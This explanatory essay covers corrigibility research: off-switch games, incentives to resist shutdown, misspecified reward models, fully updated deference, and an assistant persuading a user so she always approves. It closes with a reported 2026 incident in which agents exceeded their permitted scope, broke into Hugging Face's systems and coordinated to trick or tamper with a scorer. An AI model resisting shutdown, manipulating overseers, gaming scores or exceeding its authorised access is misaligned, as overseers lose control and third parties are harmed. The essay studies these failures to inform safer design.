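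The recommender in the earlier example started at (1, 1, 7, 7) for revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, with a true utility of 16. Suppose it raises revenue and engagement quality by 1 point each week, and the designers inspect it weekly. After four weeks they find it at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal, and stop it with utility at 20. If it instead raises each of the two by 6 points a week, the designers first see it at (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility is back to 16.

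The guarantee can also stop applying before utility reaches its maximum. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), utility is 19.2, but three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, and a proxy that can include only two must omit one of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the omitted attributes fixed and letting the system trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one. Here, three such trades raise utility to 19.7, 19.8 and then 20, the maximum. They prove that this method converges to the best state, but concede that its assumptions are hard to meet in practice.

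| What regular updates require | When this fails |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't waste what the proxy omits | It causes damage that brings it hardly any reward |
| The world changes slowly between inspections | The system acts faster than people can inspect it |
| The person knows what matters most at present | The harm is hidden or takes months to appear |
| Her values stay the same | The system changes the people who do the updating |
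| She can still replace the proxy | The system prevents her from doing so |

Developers can respond to a fast system by inspecting it more often or slowing it down. More frequent inspection works only until people run out of time to review everything. A late correction may also fail to undo the harm. The recommender's designers can restore diversity to the feed, but a patient harmed before the correction may not recover.

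Frequent inspection doesn't help if the system changes the values of the people who do the updating. Suppose the feed is at (5, 5, 5, 5), and using it has led the person in charge to stop caring about diversity. With the proxies she chooses next, the feed will move towards (5.8, 5.8, 0, 5.8). Utility rises from 15 to 17.3 by her new values but falls from 20 to 17.3 by her original ones. She approves every step, much as Bob approved of the conspiracy theories after each retraining.

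### The off-switch game

A system could also have a reason to prevent updates. If it earns reward for finishing a task, it will earn less if someone switches it off first, even if it has no desire to survive for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for conditions under which a system would do better by leaving its switch alone. Their system aims to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what she values. It has three options:

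- **Act:** carry out an action without giving her a chance to stop it.
- **Switch itself off:** this is worth 0.
- **Defer:** propose the action, and let her either allow it or switch the system off.

Suppose Alice's assistant is deciding whether to enter her in a marathon. It assigns a 60% chance to the entry being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance to it being worth −20. Acting on its own is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average. If Alice knows what she wants, deferring to her is the best option, worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ on average, because she will stop the entry whenever it would be bad for her.

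Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any belief about the action's value, provided the person always decides correctly. Deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the system thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because Alice's decision gives the assistant information it lacks. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time regardless of what she wanted, waiting would be worth −1, and the assistant would do better to switch itself off.

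People make mistakes, however. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 20e = 6 - 14e$$

| Chance that Alice errs | Value of deferring | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Defer |
| 10% | 4.6 | Defer |
| 30% | 1.8 | Defer |
| 3/7 (about 43%) | 0 | Defer or switch off |
| 50% | −1 | Switch off |

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game in a similar way, with one probability for what the person prefers and another for whether she acts rationally. Sometimes a system should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

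For an assistant that is certain the marathon is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth $10(1-e)$, so deferring loses $10e$. The assistant will therefore act without asking unless it believes that Alice never errs, in which case it is indifferent between acting and deferring.

Developers can't solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a system's uncertainty and found that it was most useful to people when that uncertainty matched its evidence. With more uncertainty, the system deferred more readily but did less good, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

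### How confidence weakens the incentive

An uncertain system can still have very little incentive to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Stuart Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. In one version, Rob believes that the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. On average, booking is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. In the other version, the range is −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that the user would like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5.

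Half a point is a small margin, so if interrupting the user makes her worse off by more than that, Rob should book without asking. Neth also points out that Rob might misunderstand the answer, perhaps by mistaking a "no" for a "yes". Asking is still better if Rob mishears up to about 31% of answers in the first version, but only up to about 1.2% in the second.

Neth also objects that a system might not value information at all. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by I. J. Good from 1967, which shows that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs exactly by the rules of probability. Exact updating takes too much computation in many realistic problems, and a system designed to give special weight to the worst case may rationally avoid evidence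 that could mislead it. These are good reasons not to treat deference as guaranteed, though they don't show how often a real system would refuse to ask.

### When an old answer looks certain

Confidence is more dangerous when people's preferences change. Suppose the assistant decides each week whether to order Alice's soup, which is worth +10 if she likes it and −20 if she doesn't. The assistant starts out 60% sure that she likes it, and it accounts for her answers being wrong 5% of the time. Asking her first is better than ordering without asking until the assistant is about 97.4% sure.

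Alice approves the soup in the first week. The assistant is then 96.6% sure, so it asks again. She approves it a second time, and the assistant, now 99.8% sure, stops asking.

Then Alice takes up running and comes to prefer pasta. An assistant that treats her preferences as fixed has no reason to check, and it will treat any unprompted objection as one of her occasional mistakes. If it also counts every meal she eats without complaint as an approval, and has recorded ten approvals, she would have to object nine times before it started asking again. The objective is now out of date, and the assistant's confidence in it makes it harder to correct.

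The assistant could avoid this by assuming a 2% chance each week that her preference has reversed. Even if it starts out nearly certain, its confidence then falls to 98% after one week and 96% after two, when it asks again. It never stops asking for long, but she has to answer a question every couple of weeks. If it assumes a chance of only 0.1% a week, it waits 27 weeks before asking again. Like averaging past measurements, this method works well only if the assistant knows roughly how fast her preference changes.

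### When the system's assumptions are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this dependence on correct assumptions is the main weakness of the approach. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A system that defers because it is uncertain must still have the right list of possibilities and interpret the person's instructions correctly. If a programmer gets either wrong, the system may ignore her even when it is uncertain.

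In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on an unknown number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, the programmers have put a plus sign where there should be a minus sign:

| $\theta$ | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, value with the sign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
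| 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty system is uncertain about $\theta$, but it calculates that the risky action is better either way, so nothing the person tells it about $\theta$ can change its choice. It loses 50 points in the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1. These losses alone lower the average by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points anyone can earn in this game. Adding a shutdown command worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that ignoring it will earn at least 2 points.

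Similarly, an assistant that treats Alice's preferences as fixed is uncertain whether she likes soup, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that she liked it in January and no longer does.

Engineers could test these assumptions, and Carey examines one proposal for doing so. The system first obeys every order, checks whether its model predicts those orders well, and defers permanently if it doesn't. This would catch many errors, but it can fail when the system can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. When the person orders the better action, the system records that its prediction was correct. It passes the test and then starts choosing the worse action by itself.

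Errors in the assumptions are likely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard models of human choice as wrong in most applications, and cites evidence that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The evidence also suggests that better models reduce these errors. Carey also points out that people need an off switch most when everything else has failed. A proof that the switch works when the rest of the system is correct gives little protection then.

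He considers building in obedience to the shutdown command directly. In his game, the person can then order the safe action first and a shutdown afterwards. She earns 1 if the system is sound and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. This works only if the faulty system can't avoid situations where the person can give the command, because it has a reason to avoid them if it can.

Rewarding the system for accepting shutdown creates other problems. If the reward is large, the system shuts down even when it is working properly, which makes it useless. The reward could instead equal whatever the system expects to earn by continuing. In one simple version of this idea, the system accepts shutdown if avoiding the command would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the command if doing so would leave it slightly better off, so small details of the environment determine whether people stay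 in control.

Carey favors a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system should also have no incentive to damage the module and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks such a module is feasible but does not construct one. The module seems a sensible addition to uncertainty about preferences, since it could still work when the assumptions are wrong.

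### When there is nothing left to learn

Critics of the approach also argue that the system stops deferring once it has learned all it can, a problem they call fully updated deference. In the off-switch game, the system leaves the decision to the person only because she knows something useful. If it can get the same information elsewhere, it may do better without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

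Suppose the assistant could study Alice's past behaviour and determine, with a 1% error rate, whether she wants to run the marathon. Disabling the switch, studying her and then deciding alone would be worth $6 - 14 \times 0.01 = 5.86$, while deferring to Alice, who errs 10% of the time, is worth 4.6. A system that expects to learn a person's preferences this accurately in the future also has a reason to avoid being switched off now, while it is still uncertain.

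Defenders of the approach can reply that a system that has learned what people value, and acts on it, is a success that nobody would need to switch off. That is right if the system learns the correct values, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, which is a reason to doubt that it will. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that observing people in several environments can narrow the possibilities, but this doesn't guarantee that a single correct answer will remain. The objection is therefore closely related to Carey's. In both, the danger is that the system becomes confident in the wrong answer, and starting it off uncertain only delays this.

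Even a system that knows exactly what a person values may need her input, because she may know facts about the world that it doesn't. But the system may also know things that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies games in which each side can have private information. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), it found that private information can lead even a system with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, suppose the assistant has seen Alice's excellent training data and knows that the marathon is worth +10 to her. Alice hasn't seen the data and would refuse to enter if asked. If the assistant can't show her the data, it earns 10 by entering her and 0 by asking. Even if the assistant is right about the marathon, Alice can't tell it apart from one that is confidently wrong.

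Preference drift weakens this objection. If people's preferences keep changing, there is always something left to learn, so a system that expects them to change has a lasting reason to ask, but only if asking is still the best way to find out.

### When the system can change the answer

A system can leave its off switch intact and still take away its value by influencing the person who would press it. In the off-switch game, the action has a fixed value to the person, and nothing in the proposal affects it. Suppose instead that Alice's assistant can persuade her to want the marathon before it asks, and that once persuaded she always values it at +10. The result depends on which of her preferences count:

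| What the assistant does | Judged by her original preferences | Judged by her preferences at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Enters her without asking | −2 | −2 |
| Asks her without persuading her | 6 | 6 |
| Persuades her, then asks | −2 | 10 |

Under real-time reward, the assistant's best option is to persuade Alice. Carroll and colleagues showed that this kind of reward can favour influence. The assistant asks permission every time and obeys every answer, and Alice always says yes. An auditor who checked only whether the switch worked would find nothing wrong. Judging the assistant by Alice's original preferences would remove its reason to persuade her, but would bring back the risk of reward lock-in.

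Neth mentions that Rob's proposal might change the user's preferences, but sets this possibility aside. He adds that letting people switch a system off would not solve the problem. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the same danger in systems that learn their reward while operating, and cites a result that the incentive becomes much weaker if the system can check its data against several sources.

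That suggests a partial remedy. Before the assistant enters Alice for a marathon, the developers could require it to get her approval through a plain form it did not design, or they could ask people who have never used the system whether its proposals are reasonable. These checks would catch persuasion that affects only Alice. They would be less useful if millions of people used the same assistant and it had influenced most of them in the same direction.

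### Assistance for people who change

The off-switch game is a type of assistance game, a model in which a person and a system share a reward function that only the person knows. The system has to infer what she wants from her actions and help her get it. Early examples had about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the method to about $10^{400}$ possible goals and demonstrated it in the building game Minecraft. *The Oversight Game* describes this as the first scalable approach.

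Considering more possible goals does not by itself account for a person whose goals change. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, still draws the human's goal once, at the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preference differ in every round. Each round, she sees her current preference and takes an action. The assistant sees only her action, responds to it, and then learns how much reward the two of them earned. If Alice puts on her running shoes, the assistant might start cooking pasta, and over many evenings the two learn what her signals mean.

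The researchers compare the total reward that the person and the assistant earn over $T$ rounds with that of the best fixed pair of rules. One rule links each of the person's preferences to an action, and the other links each of her actions to a response by the assistant. Finding the best pair would generally take far too much computation, so the researchers aim for about 63% of its reward. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The total shortfall of their methods from the 63% target grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

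This is progress on preference drift, because the guarantee holds for any sequence of preferences, however often they change. But the sequence has to be fixed before the first round. The guarantee doesn't cover a person whose next preference depends on what the assistant has just done, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn in that case. The guarantee therefore covers Alice's change from soup to pasta but not Bob's conversion.

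The proof also assumes that the person herself follows a particular learning method, rarely changing how she signals so that the assistant can keep up. Real people won't do exactly this, though they tend to keep their habits. Each round is also separate, so the model doesn't cover a long project during which the person might want to stop the system.

### Agents that pursue a score

In all these models, the system aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. Developers instead train many current agents to score well on tasks, and such an agent can predict that people would object to an action and take it anyway.

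In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their permitted scope during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to cheat on their tasks as a primary cause and states that no human directed the agents' actions. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents most often joined to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

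The incident is an example of reward hacking, not of changed preferences. OpenAI never wanted the agents to attack another company. The score differed from the beginning from what the developers wanted, so newer data about their preferences would not have prevented the incident.

Inspection can also come too late to prevent harm. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm that led to their discovery until 19 July, and its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI then regained control by stopping the tests and quarantining the model mainly responsible, but the agents had already done the damage.
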